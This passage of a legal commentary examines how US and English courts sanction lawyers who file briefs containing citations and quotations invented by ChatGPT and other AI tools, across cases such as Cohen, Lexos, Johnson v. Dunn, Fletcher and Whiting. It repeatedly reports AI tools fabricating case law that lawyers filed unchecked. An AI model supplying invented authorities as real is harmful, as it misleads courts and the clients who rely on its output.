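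He could have argued, on a technical reading, that Rule 11(b)(2) covers legal contentions and that his was correct. Judges do sometimes end supervision early, and Perry cited real decisions to prove it. This argument exposes a gap in the rule that *Mata* did not, because the brief there was mostly worthless. The argument probably would have failed, because he also told the judge that the appeals court had upheld three particular decisions, which was false. A judge could treat that statement as a false contention itself, or treat the failure to check as the breach, as Barbier did with Jalen Harris in New Orleans. But a drafter could remove the doubt by requiring the signer to certify that the cited authorities exist.

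### Iovino: a Virginia court follows Cohen

*Cohen* soon had an influence outside New York. Karen Iovino was suing a federal contractor, Michael Stapleton Associates, for retaliating against her as a whistleblower. When her lawyers objected to an order limiting how they could question witnesses, they cited two cases that appeared not to exist and attributed two quotations to real cases that did not contain them. The company pointed this out under the heading "ChatGPT run amok". According to eDiscovery Today's *Show Cause Why They Should Not Be Sanctioned* (2024), Judge Thomas Cullen rejected the objections in July 2024 and ordered her lawyers to explain themselves.

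Cullen had noticed that nobody had answered the company's accusation. He also mentioned bad faith and deliberate attempts to deceive as conduct that the rule covers, in an order quoted in e-Discovery Team's *Another AI Hallucination Case with Sanctions Threatened Because of ‘All-Too-Human’ Mistakes* (2024).

Replying to the judge in *Response to Order to Show Cause*, Guyer and Adams (2024) blamed AI-assisted research tools, including paid ones from established legal publishers. They said the two missing cases were real but had the wrong citations. One, which they had attributed to a Virginia court in 2017, was a Massachusetts decision from 2016. They conceded that the quotations were inaccurate but said they reflected the law. They cited *Cohen* to argue that a judge who raises sanctions himself must find bad faith before imposing them, and they denied intending to deceive.

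They also said that no one on the team had read the company's accusation until the judge's order arrived. They argued that the court's procedure did not allow them to file a reply, and that failing to act after signing could not be a violation. The second argument is hard to reconcile with the words "later advocating" in the 1993 rule. But the committee's note, as Castel quotes it, refers to lawyers who keep advocating a position after *learning* that it has no merit, and lawyers who don't open their opponent's brief can say they never learned that.

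In October 2024, Judge Cullen declined to sanction anyone in the Virginia case. Rodriguez reports that he drew on *Cohen* and based his decision on the lack of any sign that the lawyers had meant to mislead him. He did not have to follow New York's bad-faith test, because the Fourth Circuit has not adopted it.

The outcome is not easy to reconcile with LoDuca's. Castel treated LoDuca's failure to read his opponent's reply as conscious avoidance, while Iovino's lawyers mentioned the same failure as part of their defense. LoDuca kept ignoring the problem after two court orders, whereas Iovino's lawyers responded to the first order in their case. Their errors were also less flagrant if the two decisions they cited exist and were only miscited. But in both lawsuits, a lawyer who read the opponent's brief would have known about the problem.

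### What the bad-faith test catches and what it misses

A judge cannot observe what a lawyer believed when signing a filing. The best evidence usually comes later, when somebody questions the filing and the lawyer either admits the mistake or makes excuses. The bad-faith test therefore works better against a cover-up than against a failure to check. Steven Schwartz's sworn statements contradicted each other, which gave the judge proof of bad faith. David Schwartz gave one consistent account and apologised, and the judge had no reason to doubt him.

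The test rightly rewards a prompt confession, which limits the damage a fake case can do. But it also, oddly, puts a lawyer who checks a case and ignores the result in more danger than one who never checks, even if both submit the same fake to the judge. Steven Schwartz tried to look up *Varghese*, and the failed search became the main evidence against him. David Schwartz looked up nothing, so he never came across a fact that could show he knew. Steven Schwartz was not punished for searching, though. He could have told the court what he had found, or left the case out if he searched before the first filing, which his testimony leaves unclear.

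The test is also weak when several people handle the work. Cohen knew that the cases came from Bard but thought his lawyer, Schwartz, would vet them. Schwartz knew that he had not vetted them, but he took them for Perry's research and did not know that a chatbot was involved, so publicity about *Mata* could not have put him on guard. Both men were sincere because each was missing a different fact. In *Business Guides*, Justice O'Connor had warned of roughly this outcome, in which a careless client and a trusting lawyer both escape sanction.

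The test does reach lawyers who persist, such as Steven Feldman in *Flycatcher v. Affable*, which ended in a default judgment. Law360's *Judge Says AI Errors Show Atty Can't 'Learn' From Mistakes* quotes Judge Failla's finding that Feldman "refuses to verify" his submissions. The court had warned him repeatedly, so no judge could accept that he trusted the citations.

### The case for sparing sincere lawyers

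Defenders of the bad-faith test can say that *Cohen* was decided correctly. David Schwartz made an honest mistake, confessed to it and was publicly embarrassed. The fake citations did not change the result, because Furman refused the request on other grounds. Cohen had testified that he was not guilty of tax evasion and that he had lied when he pleaded guilty to it. A formal sanction would have added little except a mark on Schwartz's record.

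That mark can be serious. Guyer and Adams quote an appeals court as saying that a reprimand may hurt a lawyer more than a fine, because lawyers depend on their reputations. Castel also saw a reason for restraint in the judge's acting as both accuser and fact-finder, and requiring proof of bad faith is one way to impose that restraint.

Honest people can also easily repeat a fake citation. The lawyers defending Steven Schwartz and his firm accidentally listed three of the invented cases among the authorities in their own brief. They caught the error themselves and corrected it promptly, and Castel called it an innocent mistake. Putting them in the same category as their client would seem absurd.

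A finding of good faith doesn't have to end the matter either. In *Park v. Kim* (2024), which Gunder describes, a lawyer named Jae Lee cited a case that ChatGPT made up. The Second Circuit referred her to its grievance panel for investigation because she had not read the case she cited. A disciplinary body can look at a lawyer's competence even if no judge has decided whether she lied.

These are good reasons to reserve "bad faith" for people who deserve it, but they don't require judges to excuse everyone else. Under an objective test, a judge can find that a lawyer was honest but careless, as Barbier said in substance about Harris, and impose a small penalty or none.

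The New York rule may even weaken the term "bad faith", which it is supposed to protect. A judge there who wants to penalise a careless lawyer without a request from the other side has to call the carelessness bad faith. Mealey's *Court Issues $1,000 Sanction For AI Cites, Says Apologies Not Enough* (2025) reports that a federal magistrate judge on Long Island did so. The judge held that submitting AI's fake citations was itself bad faith, but imposed a sanction of only $1,000. Three months later, another New York magistrate judge declined to fine lawyers who had filed fake citations in a school employment dispute (Smith, *NY Judge Declines Monetary Sanctions Over Fake AI Citations*, 2025).

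## Lexos and Johnson v. Dunn: who answers when several lawyers share the work

In *Cohen*, each man trusted someone else to check the citations, and nobody did. The same thing happened on a larger scale in *Lexos*, a Kansas patent case, and *Johnson v. Dunn*, an Alabama prison case. In both, one lawyer used ChatGPT and several colleagues, unaware of this, let their names go on the filings. The Kansas judge applied the objective test. The Alabama judge couldn't use Rule 11 and had to look for bad faith, but she also punished lawyers who had no idea anyone had used AI.

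### Five names on the Kansas briefs

In *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc.* (2026), decided by the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas, Lexos accused Overstock, an online retailer, of infringing its patents on altering the cursor on a web page. Lexos's technical expert had left out half of the agreed definition of "cursor image", so Overstock asked the court to exclude his evidence. Sandeep Seth, a patent lawyer with more than 30 years' experience, wrote most of Lexos's response. He used ChatGPT twice to find supporting cases. The second time, he told it to take the role of a judge and write an order rejecting Overstock's request.

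The brief cited 11 decisions that did not exist, did not contain the words Seth quoted or did not support his argument. The docket number given for *Hockett v. City of Topeka* belonged to a Social Security appeal handled by Judge Julie Robinson, who was now reading the brief. Seth also quoted *Liquid Dynamics* as saying that courts should not exclude an expert simply for using the wrong definition. The quotation was invented, and in the real decision the appeals court had upheld the exclusion of expert evidence based on a wrong definition. Three of the false quotations also went into a second brief.

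In its reply, Overstock pointed out the errors. Eight days later Lexos asked to file a corrected brief with new authority. Robinson refused to allow a "do-over" and let Lexos only delete the bad material, which left three case citations in the brief. She then ordered all five lawyers listed on the signature blocks to explain themselves.

| Lawyer | Part in the briefs | Explanation | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
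| Sandeep Seth, co-counsel | Main author; used ChatGPT and did not check | New to the tool; mother and aunt were dying; had meant to check | $5,000; loss of permission to appear in the case; must report himself to state regulators and file new checking procedures |
| Christopher Joe, lead lawyer and head of the firm Buether Joe | Read neither brief | Took no part in them; his firm banned AI | $3,000; must file new procedures for the firm |
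| Kenneth Kula, senior counsel at Buether Joe | Read neither brief | Was working on a different motion, then on holiday abroad; his firm banned AI | $3,000 |
| David Cooper, local counsel | Read both on the day they were due; checked no citations | Nothing looked suspicious; trusted Seth and Doell | $1,000 |
| Michael Doell, associate at Buether Joe | Drafted other parts of one brief; made small edits to Seth's work | Nobody expected him to review a senior lawyer's research | Nothing beyond the public admonishment that all five received |

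All five stressed that they had not acted in bad faith. Robinson answered that they could break the rule without bad faith, because her circuit applies the objective test even when the judge raises the issue. Under *Pavelic*, each signer's duty to inquire was nondelegable, and none of the five had verified the cases. Joe and Kula had made no inquiry, which she said could not be reasonable no matter how experienced the colleague they trusted was. Cooper had read the briefs, but that could not show him whether the cases existed. He had caught an incomplete citation in an earlier draft, so he knew how to look one up. Doell would have found the errors too if he had checked.

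Under New York's bad-faith test, all five lawyers might have avoided sanctions. Robinson accepted that Seth had not set out to deceive her, and the other four did not know he had used ChatGPT. A New York judge could have sanctioned them only by treating their failure to check as bad faith, as Castel did with LoDuca.

Robinson considered the differences between the lawyers when she chose the penalties. Seth was most at fault because he alone knew where the citations came from, and he let his colleagues add their names without telling them. She also faulted him for using a tool he admitted he did not understand. She was sympathetic about his family, but pointed out that he could have asked for more time or asked the other lawyers for help. She was less patient with his claim that about 95% of the brief was human work. She compared the two versions and found that ChatGPT had supplied every citation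 except the generic ones about expert evidence.

Unlike Joe and Kula, Cooper expressed remorse and accepted that he had breached a duty, and Robinson said she gave that heavy weight. But he had also read the briefs, so it is impossible to say how much of the $2,000 difference was for candor and how much was for doing some of the work.

Doell was not fined, although he had handled Seth's draft and was better placed than Joe or Kula to notice a fake. Robinson thought Doell's superiors had put him in an "untenable position" by asking him for technical edits to a much more senior lawyer's work without supervising the filing themselves. Joe and Kula could have assigned someone to check the citations or taken their names off the briefs. It makes sense to fine people who could arrange a check more heavily than an associate who would have had to challenge a senior colleague. The finding that Doell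 breached the rule still matters because it gives the next associate a reason to insist on checking.

### An Alabama case outside Rule 11

*Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama, began when a prisoner, Frankie Johnson, sued Jefferson Dunn, the former head of the state's prison system. The large law firm Butler Snow defended Dunn. In May 2025 the firm filed two routine motions, one for permission to question Johnson under oath and the other to make him answer written questions and produce documents.

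William Cranford drafted both motions. Matthew Reeves, a partner, added citations from ChatGPT without checking them. Cranford checked the additions for grammar and typos, then signed and filed the motions. William Lunsford, who led the practice group, did not review the first motion. He skimmed the second and approved it by email within about 15 minutes. Johnson's lawyers found five false citations across the two motions.

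Judge Anna Manasco could not apply Rule 11, which has excluded discovery motions since 1993. The drafters had expected the discovery rules to deal with misconduct in those motions, but she found nothing in those rules that covered false statements of law, a gap she thought was unintended. Alabama's professional rule on honesty to courts forbids *knowing* false statements, and none of the three lawyers had known that the citations were false. She therefore had to rely on the court's inherent power. In the Eleventh Circuit, sanctions under that power require subjective bad faith or conduct "tantamount to bad faith". Simple recklessness isn't enough, but a judge may find that the standard is met if the conduct is so egregious that only someone acting in bad faith could have committed it.

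Manasco found that all three lawyers met that standard:

- Reeves had ignored his firm's policy and repeated warnings, from courts and colleagues, that AI tools invent cases. She called this "recklessness in the extreme".
- Cranford did not know that Reeves had used AI, but he signed both motions without looking up a single addition, when even a spot check would have revealed the problem.
- Lunsford did not know either, but he was responsible for all the firm's work for the prison system, and he neither checked the citations nor asked anyone else to. Three hours after Manasco ordered the lawyers to explain themselves, he asked to be excused from the hearing because he had another one in Georgia the following day. He had not yet looked into the accusation. He later told her that his team often reused legal research from its earlier filings.

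In *Reasonable or Overreach?* (2025), Ralph Artigliere, a retired judge, and William Hamilton, a law professor, criticised the decision and doubted that it could be bad faith for a lawyer to rely on an experienced partner's edits. That objection is persuasive for Cranford. An obvious innocent explanation is that he trusted his boss, so it's hard to say that only a person in bad faith could have done what he did. The finding against Lunsford has more support because he was in charge and seemed unconcerned when the problem came to light. But his attempt to miss the hearing is better evidence of his attitude afterwards than of what he believed when the firm filed the motions.

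Manasco wrote that Cranford's conduct would have been a "textbook" violation of Rule 11 if the rule had applied. She also said she did not read the Eleventh Circuit's "akin to contempt" test as requiring subjective bad faith. Because she could not use Rule 11, which would have let her sanction Cranford for carelessness alone, she had to either describe his carelessness as equivalent to dishonesty or not sanction him.

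### Why Manasco thought a fine was too little

In earlier cases over invented citations, judges had mostly imposed fines of $500 to $5,000. Manasco thought the growing list of cases proved that fines and embarrassment did not work. That is weak proof, because many more lawyers were using AI by 2025, and the list leaves out everyone who checked their citations for fear of a fine. Her other reason was that the Alabama Attorney General's office had told her Lunsford was still its "counsel of choice", so he had not lost the client over the episode.

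She disqualified all three lawyers from the case, publicly reprimanded them and referred them to the Alabama State Bar and any other authorities that had licensed them. She also ordered them to send her order, within ten days, to every lawyer in their firm and to the client, opposing lawyers and judge in each of their pending cases. A lawyer with a busy practice would probably find that requirement far more painful than a $5,000 fine.

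The firm argued that real decisions supported the points for which the lawyers had cited fake ones. Manasco called that "a stroke of pure luck" and refused to reduce the penalty, because a lighter one would tempt lawyers who already felt sure of the law to skip checking their citations. She also refused to count the bad publicity in their favour, although Castel had done so in *Mata*. But she did not suspend them from practising in her court. Butler Snow had hired another firm, Morgan Lewis, which assigned 28 lawyers to check more than 2,400 citations in the group's other filings. They found no further fabrications.

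Artigliere and Hamilton contrasted this with *Lacey v. State Farm*, decided two months earlier. In that case, a large team of lawyers from two firms submitted AI-generated errors and then corrected only the two that the special master had asked about. The special master made the firms pay about $31,000 and sanctioned no individual. Artigliere and Hamilton proposed that judges separately assess the harm, each lawyer's culpability, what the lawyers did to put things right, and what deterrence requires.

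The proposal exposes a weakness in *Johnson*. Manasco examined each lawyer's conduct separately but gave all three the same sanctions, although only Reeves had used ChatGPT and only he had broken the firm's AI policy. Robinson's graduated fines fit the evidence better.

Manasco released the other two lawyers whose names appeared on the motions. Cranford had added Lynette Potter's name to one by mistake. Daniel Chism, an associate, had received copies of the drafts but had not worked on them, and nothing indicated that he had let anyone use his signature. Doell, by contrast, had edited the brief and did not dispute signing it. Manasco also declined to sanction Dunn, who had not known what his lawyers were doing.

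She also released Butler Snow, because the firm's own conduct had been reasonable. Under Rule 11, the firm would ordinarily have had to share responsibility for its lawyers' violations, as it acknowledged. Because the rule doesn't cover discovery motions, the firm avoided that responsibility, while its lawyers ended up with a finding close to bad faith.

### Local counsel who receive the brief late

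Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found three lawyers had violated rules of professional conduct through a brief containing authorities invented by AI. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on two of them but did not fine the third, who was local counsel. The third lawyer took responsibility for the errors, though he said he had received the filing at the last minute.

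Late arrival did not prevent the finding against him, and Cooper, who received the Kansas briefs on the day they were due, still paid $1,000. Jeffrey Goldin, the local lawyer in *Lifetime Well LLC v. Ibspot.com Inc* (Kearney, 2026), a trademark case in Philadelphia, also avoided a fine. He had signed a motion from a New York lawyer, Yen-Yi Anderson, without reading the cases in it, and the judge's staff found at least eight false or misused citations. Kearney held that local counsel "is not a rubber stamp" and that Goldin had broken Rule 11. But Goldin admitted it, took a course and arranged to receive future drafts earlier. Kearney told him to send the opinion and his new AI policy to a local lawyers' association so that others could learn from them.

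Anderson had given the research to a new law clerk, a recent graduate who used Lexis+ AI and another tool from the same publisher. When opposing counsel pointed out a false quotation, Anderson did not recheck the rest of the motion, even though her staff discovered that same day that the clerk had used AI in two other cases. Anderson fired the clerk after the judge ordered an explanation. Kearney fined Anderson $4,000, which she had to pay from her own money to a legal charity, partly because she had fired the clerk before examining her own failure to supervise.

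Local counsel who ignore a warning can fare much worse, as an Oregon case shows. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) describes *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a family dispute over a winery in which the plaintiffs' briefs contained 15 invented cases and eight invented quotations over five months. According to UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist*, the court had warned local counsel to participate meaningfully in the case, and he did not. The court ordered him to pay more than $14,000, which was 15% of the defendants' costs for that round of briefing. The visiting lawyer owed the rest, over $80,000.

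### How judges divide the penalty

Robinson and Kearney both first decided whether each lawyer had made a reasonable inquiry. They considered each lawyer's role, knowledge and candor only when setting the penalty. In their rulings, both also described other cases in which judges divided fines among lawyers on the same side.

| Case | Person who used AI | Other lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| *Wadsworth v. Walmart* (Wyoming, 2025) | $3,000 and removal from the case | $1,000 each for two who let their names go on papers they had not read |
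| *Mattox v. Product Innovations Research* (Oklahoma, 2025) | $3,000 | $2,000 for a lawyer in the case who did not sign; $1,000 for one who signed without reviewing |
| *N.Z. v. Fenix* (California, 2025) | $3,000 | $10,000 for co-counsel who signed |
| *Lexos* (Kansas, 2026) | $5,000 and loss of permission to appear | $3,000, $3,000, $1,000 and nothing |
| *Lifetime Well* (Pennsylvania, 2026) | No sanction for the law clerk, whom Anderson fired | $4,000 for Anderson; no fine for Goldin |

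The person who used AI usually pays the most, but *Fenix* is an exception. According to Kearney, the firm that signed the brief normally checked other firms' contributions but skipped the check because it trusted the drafter. The firm was fined $10,000, more than three times the drafter's fine. A firm that skips a working safeguard is arguably more to blame than one that never thought of having one, but a judge who punishes it more harshly has to be careful not to discourage firms from adopting safeguards.

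Candor also counts for less than *Lexos* alone suggests. Reeves, Cranford and Lunsford apologised, and Manasco believed them, but she still disqualified all three. Seth was the first to admit what had happened but received the largest fine in his case. An admission seems to help most when the lawyer's part in the error was small.

### Whether every signer must repeat the same check

If each signer has a personal duty, five lawyers might each have to look up the same citations, and the client could receive five bills. That would be wasteful, and it would penalise large teams for sharing out work, which is the reason for having a team.

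Robinson said that Joe and Kula did not have to sign. Rule 11(a) requires only one lawyer's signature. Her court also requires a local lawyer to sign any paper that a visiting lawyer signs, but no rule required all five names. A lawyer who did not work on a brief can leave the signing to those who did. Not signing removes the most obvious ground for a sanction, but it is not complete protection, since the judge in *Mattox* fined a lawyer who had not signed.

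Lawyers who sign a filing need not all do the same work, because the 1983 committee note lets a signer give some weight to another lawyer's work. In *Lexos* and *Johnson*, nobody had checked the false citations, so neither judge had to decide whether one careful check would have been enough for everyone. Judge Manasco faulted Lunsford for not asking someone else to check, which implies that asking would have counted somewhat in his favor.

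Kearney was stricter. Anderson said she had told the law clerk to "double confirm" the citations and that the clerk had assured her it was done. Kearney held that this was not enough because Anderson had not checked the citations herself. The result is easy to defend on the facts, since the clerk was confirming her own research and Anderson had only the clerk's word for it. But Kearney's reasoning also seems to cover a lawyer who relied on an independent checker, and that goes too far. If a second person has looked up every case and attached a copy of each decision, a co-signer who opens some of them and reads the main ones has good reason to trust the rest.

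Spot checks without that fuller check are less reliable. The main *Lexos* brief cited about 14 cases, 11 of them faulty. A co-signer who looked up two at random and read the relevant pages would have had about a 97% chance of finding a problem. But one of the *Johnson* motions contained only one false citation. If a brief has 30 citations and one is fake, a lawyer who checks three will miss it nine times out of ten. So someone has to check every citation, but once is enough if the other signers can see that it was done.

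### Which firm policies helped

Joe and Kula relied on Buether Joe's ban on using AI to write court papers. Robinson gave the ban little credit because the firm offered no evidence of training or enforcement, the ban did not apply to Seth, who worked elsewhere, and it did nothing to make anyone check citations. She gave equally little credit to Seth's promise never to use AI to find cases again, since his violation was failing to understand the tool and to check its output. She ordered both Seth and Joe to file procedures for ensuring that the authorities in their firms' papers were accurate.

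She thought more highly of the policy at Cooper's firm, Fisher Patterson, which allows generative AI only with the client's consent and a supervising lawyer's permission, and requires the author to verify the results independently. The firm was also preparing a rule that its lawyers must check every citation themselves when they act as local counsel. Such a check would have caught Seth's errors even though Cooper did not know that Seth had used ChatGPT. Cooper had also voluntarily stopped sponsoring visiting lawyers for a year.

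Anderson adopted a policy of firing anyone who used AI, and her firm ran the clerk's explanations through AI detectors. Kearney noted that nothing in her response showed anyone reading the cases. A detector can only suggest who or what wrote a passage, and a person can misquote a decision without AI. The threat of immediate dismissal may also make junior lawyers less likely to admit they used AI, which their supervisors need to know. Goldin's new arrangement is more useful because it gives him the time and material for a real check. Anderson must send him each draft at least 48 hours before the deadline, with copies of all the authorities.

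Butler Snow had taken the best precautions. In June 2023 it warned all its lawyers that AI output could look well researched and be completely wrong, and it required written permission to use AI and full checks by traditional methods. Manasco treated this as evidence that the firm had taken reasonable care, and the same warnings as evidence against Reeves, who had ignored them. In a Delaware state case, according to Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500* (2026), the judge fined the lawyer who had failed to verify a brief and likewise did not penalise his firm.

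But Butler Snow's policy had not stopped the false citations from reaching the court. Cranford did not normally check citations that his supervisors added, and Lunsford did not expect him to. A rule about AI could not help Cranford, who didn't know that Reeves had used AI. The firm told Manasco that it would now require every authority to be checked before filing, and would make clear that junior lawyers must verify any paper they sign, even one sent by a senior lawyer.

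## Senior courts in 2025 and 2026: Ayinde, Fletcher, Whiting and Dec

Rule 11 applies in federal trial courts, so it does not cover briefs filed on appeal. Appeals judges dealing with invented citations had to choose another basis for penalties and decide whether to penalise lawyers who were honest but careless. Six of these courts ruled on the problem between 9 February and 30 March 2026. The High Court of England and Wales had faced it in June 2025. In all seven courts, judges criticised or penalised lawyers without first establishing that they had meant to deceive anyone. Intent mattered mainly when the judges considered harsher measures.

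### The powers of an appeals court

Federal appeals courts have two written rules of their own for sanctions. Under Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 38, they can order the side that brought a frivolous appeal to pay damages, which may include the opponent's legal fees, and up to double costs. Under Rule 46(c), they can discipline a lawyer for "conduct unbecoming a member of the bar" or for breaking a court rule. Both rules require notice and a chance to respond, and neither specifies a state of mind. The courts also have inherent power to impose sanctions, and some have local rules that let them punish a breach of a state's professional rules.

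The Tenth Circuit (2026) chose Rule 38 in *Amarsingh v. Frontier Airlines*. Kusmin Amarsingh, a lawyer representing herself, had sued the airline after it left her off an overbooked flight. Her brief cited seven cases that ChatGPT had made up. She said she had not intended to misrepresent the law, but the judges held that the test was not subjective bad faith. They considered whether her conduct, "viewed objectively", showed intentional or reckless disregard of her duties, and found it reckless because she had not confirmed that any of the cases existed. They did not discuss whether she knew of the risk, so their test is close to negligence when nobody has looked up the citations.

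### Fletcher: an appeal about failing to investigate

A trial judge in Texas ordered a lawyer named Shawn Jaffer and his firm to pay about $33,000 in legal fees, partly because he had sued two companies over an alleged identity theft with hardly any investigation. Jaffer appealed, and Heather Hersh, a lawyer at his firm, signed the reply brief. The Fifth Circuit cancelled the fee award in January 2026 because Jaffer had not had enough opportunity to defend himself and because one of the two laws behind the award did not apply. But Elrod (2026), in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, listed 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements of law or fact in Hersh's brief.

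Hersh had attributed 15 of the quotations to real decisions and one to her opponent's brief. Two supposedly came from *Cooter & Gell*, the Supreme Court's decision on the purpose of Rule 11. She also wrote that an earlier Fifth Circuit decision had reversed a sanction, when it had upheld one, and that nobody had served Jaffer with a Rule 11 motion, when one of the companies had. Elrod observed that AI errors are now often false quotations from real cases, and that these are harder to recognise than fake cases. To catch one, a lawyer has to open the decision and search for the quoted words, because looking up the citation only confirms that the case exists.

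On 18 December 2025 the court ordered Hersh to explain whether and how she had verified the brief. She answered that she had relied on "publicly available versions of the cases" and did not mention AI. The judges did not find this credible and sent her more questions. She then named six websites and research services. The judges searched the case summaries on the free sites and found none of the false quotations. The other two services were generative AI products. When asked directly, she admitted using AI but said she had used it only to organise her arguments and break up long paragraphs. She described no steps to check the facts in the brief, so the court concluded that she had taken none.

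Elrod fined Hersh $2,500 under Rule 46(c) and the court's inherent power. The court had earlier considered making lawyers certify that a human had checked any AI-generated text, but dropped the idea because it thought the existing rules were enough. Under Rule 46(c), Elrod treated the unchecked brief as unbecoming conduct in itself. She did not find that Hersh had knowingly filed false quotations, and had no reason to doubt that Hersh first learned of the errors from the court. Under the court's inherent power, Elrod called the brief an abuse of the judicial process and treated Hersh's misleading answers as a further reason for the sanction. She did not say whether inherent power required bad faith, although the answers would have been good evidence of it.

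Elrod wrote that the court would probably have imposed a lesser sanction if Hersh had accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming. Under an earlier Fifth Circuit decision, a warning may be enough for a first offense that was not intentional or malicious if the lawyer has already apologised. Elrod thought these factors did not help Hersh, whom another Texas judge had sanctioned in June 2025 for reckless conduct in a different case.

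### Whiting and Dec: two dozen errors and three

Neighbouring circuits imposed the heaviest and one of the lightest penalties of those seven weeks. Van Irion and Russ Egli were the lawyers in three appeals arising from a dispute over a city fireworks show in Athens, Tennessee. They represented Glenn Whiting and, in one appeal, Irion himself. Bush (2026), in *Whiting v. City of Athens*, counted more than two dozen fake citations and misrepresentations in their briefs, excluding typing errors and anything arguable. Some were central to the appeals. In one brief, the lawyers complained that the trial judge had imposed sanctions without warning, although the city had filed a motion asking for them.

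The Sixth Circuit ordered the two lawyers to supply copies of every authority they had cited, say who wrote the briefs and whether they had used AI, and describe how they had checked the citations. Irion and Egli provided none of this. They said the order was void because the court's clerk had signed it, and accused the judges of harassment and improper private communications. LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) notes that the court never expressly found that they had used AI.

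Bush used Rule 38 first, noting that an appeal can be frivolous without anyone intending it. He distinguished appeals that no argument could have won from those in which the lawyers' actual arguments were frivolous, and put *Whiting* in the second group. He accepted that some of Whiting's legal propositions were legitimate and that real authority might have supported a reversal, but held that this did not excuse the fakes, because judges assess the arguments a lawyer makes, and inventing case law misrepresents the law. This reasoning also closes the gap that *Cohen* exposed in Rule 11, where a fake citation may support a correct statement of law.

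Under Rule 38, though, a court can only order payments to the other side. To fine the lawyers as well, Bush used the court's inherent power, which in his circuit requires bad faith or something equivalent. He asked whether the appeal was meritless, whether the lawyers knew or should have known this, and whether they had an improper motive. He found an improper motive because they had used the courts to seek a result the law did not allow and had refused to explain the citations when asked.

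The first half of that reasoning is weak. Bush had said in a footnote that genuine decisions might have supported a reversal, so the fake citations alone do not show that the lawyers sought something the law ruled out. The refusal to explain is better evidence, as is his later finding that they had asserted claims they knew were meritless in order to drain the city's resources.

Irion and Egli had to pay all of their opponents' reasonable legal fees for the three appeals, plus double costs, and each had to pay the court $15,000. Bush set the fines that high because the misconduct spanned three cases and smaller fines had not stopped other lawyers. He also counted the lawyers' defiance, disrespect and disciplinary records against them. Tennessee's highest court had censured Egli in 2017 for lack of candor, and a federal trial court had suspended Irion for five years in August 2025 for lying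 to it. Bush did not sanction Whiting, because nothing showed he had taken part.

Seventeen days later, the Seventh Circuit decided an immigration case in which Danuta Dec's lawyer had cited two decisions and one quotation that did not exist. All three were in the section of the brief on the standard of review, which determines how closely the appeals court examines the decision below. Nobody disputed that standard. According to FindLaw's text of *Dec v. Mullin*, the lawyer could not explain the errors at the hearing. She wrote afterwards that she had presumably copied the passage from an old brief, which she could no longer find. She denied using AI, saying she was "way too technologically challenged to even attempt" it, but she said the error was clearly hers and apologised to the court and her opponent.

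The court publicly admonished her but declined to start proceedings for anything more. It was persuaded that the errors "were not made knowingly or intentionally", and found her denial of AI use plausible because the errors were few and mainly supported an undisputed point. The judges also noted that the government's lawyers had missed the fakes. They still said she should have been more careful, and that checking is easier than ever because a lawyer can submit a whole brief to Westlaw or LexisNexis and have its citations checked.

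The two decisions can't show how much an apology reduces a penalty. Irion and Egli made at least eight times as many errors, some on decisive points, and had disciplinary records, so they would have deserved a heavier penalty even if they had apologised at once.

The Seventh Circuit was harsher in *Perez-Castillo*, another immigration appeal, two months after *Dec*. It fined a lawyer $5,000 for two briefs containing cases and quotations that ChatGPT had invented, as Sawicki (2026) reported in *7th Circ. Fines Deported Migrant's Atty For ChatGPT Misuse*. About half the cases in the opening brief did not exist or were not Seventh Circuit cases as labelled, and nearly every quotation was untraceable, according to Illinois Lawyer Now's *Seventh Circuit Sanctions Attorney for Filing Brief with AI Hallucinations* (2026). Between the two decisions, a federal judge in Indiana cited recent Seventh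 Circuit guidance in reducing a proposed sanction for faulty AI citations from $7,500 to $2,000, as Konnath (2026) reported in *Bad AI Citation Sanction Slashed Amid 7th Circ. Guidance*.

### McCarthy: when not reading the cases helps the lawyer

Chung (2026), in *McCarthy v. United States Drug Enforcement Administration*, applied two professional rules, one of which requires knowledge, to the same conduct. Daniel Pallen had appealed a decision of the federal drug agency to the Third Circuit, arguing that the agency had treated his client more harshly than others. As proof, he included summaries of eight of its earlier decisions. He got the AI-generated summaries from someone who was not a lawyer, and polished their wording without checking any of them. One of the decisions did not exist, and the summaries of the other seven were badly wrong.

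The government listed the errors in its response. Pallen read the list and began to suspect AI was involved, but still did not look up the decisions. In his reply brief he called the errors "minor discrepancies". A few days later he concluded that the summaries had come from AI, and again did nothing. He did not look at the decisions until three months later, when the court ordered him to produce copies.

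Pennsylvania's rule on candor forbids a lawyer to "knowingly" make a false statement to a court. Chung thought it was debatable whether Pallen knew his statements were false, because he had not read the decisions. She considered whether recklessness might be enough, but would not read it into a rule that specifies knowledge, so Pallen did not violate the rule. Castel would probably have been less forgiving, since he had treated LoDuca's failure to read his opponent's reply as conscious avoidance. Judge Roth, dissenting in part in *McCarthy*, would have found a violation because, in her view, a lawyer's own statements about the law must rest on a reasonably diligent inquiry, a standard close to the wording of Rule 11.

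The majority solved the problem by applying the state's competence rule, which requires the thoroughness a case reasonably needs, regardless of what the lawyer believed. Chung found that Pallen had broken the rule by failing to check the decisions before he filed and again after the government's warning. She reprimanded him. She wrote that he would probably have had to pay as well if the Third Circuit had addressed AI before and had warned him that it was considering the competence rule.

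The Fourth Circuit also based its decision in *In re Nwaubani* (2026) on the lawyer's conduct. Eric Nwaubani had cited three nonexistent cases in an employment discrimination appeal and denied using AI. The judges did not decide whether he had used it, because filing a brief with nonexistent cases interferes with the administration of justice however the cases got there. They held that a reasonable attorney would have discovered the errors. Nwaubani said he had meant to cite other cases, but one of those was about an injury at a horse farm. The court publicly admonished him.

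### Ayinde: an English ladder of penalties

English judges do not have Rule 11 either, but they have other powers that require different degrees of fault. Sharp (2025) set them out in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*, a judgment on two unrelated lawsuits.

The most serious possibility is a criminal charge of perverting the course of justice, which carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. It requires that a lawyer deliberately put false material before the court to interfere with justice. Contempt of court is the next most serious and carries a maximum of two years. A lawyer who presents false material as genuine commits contempt if he knows it is false or has no honest belief that it is true, but not if he is only negligent.

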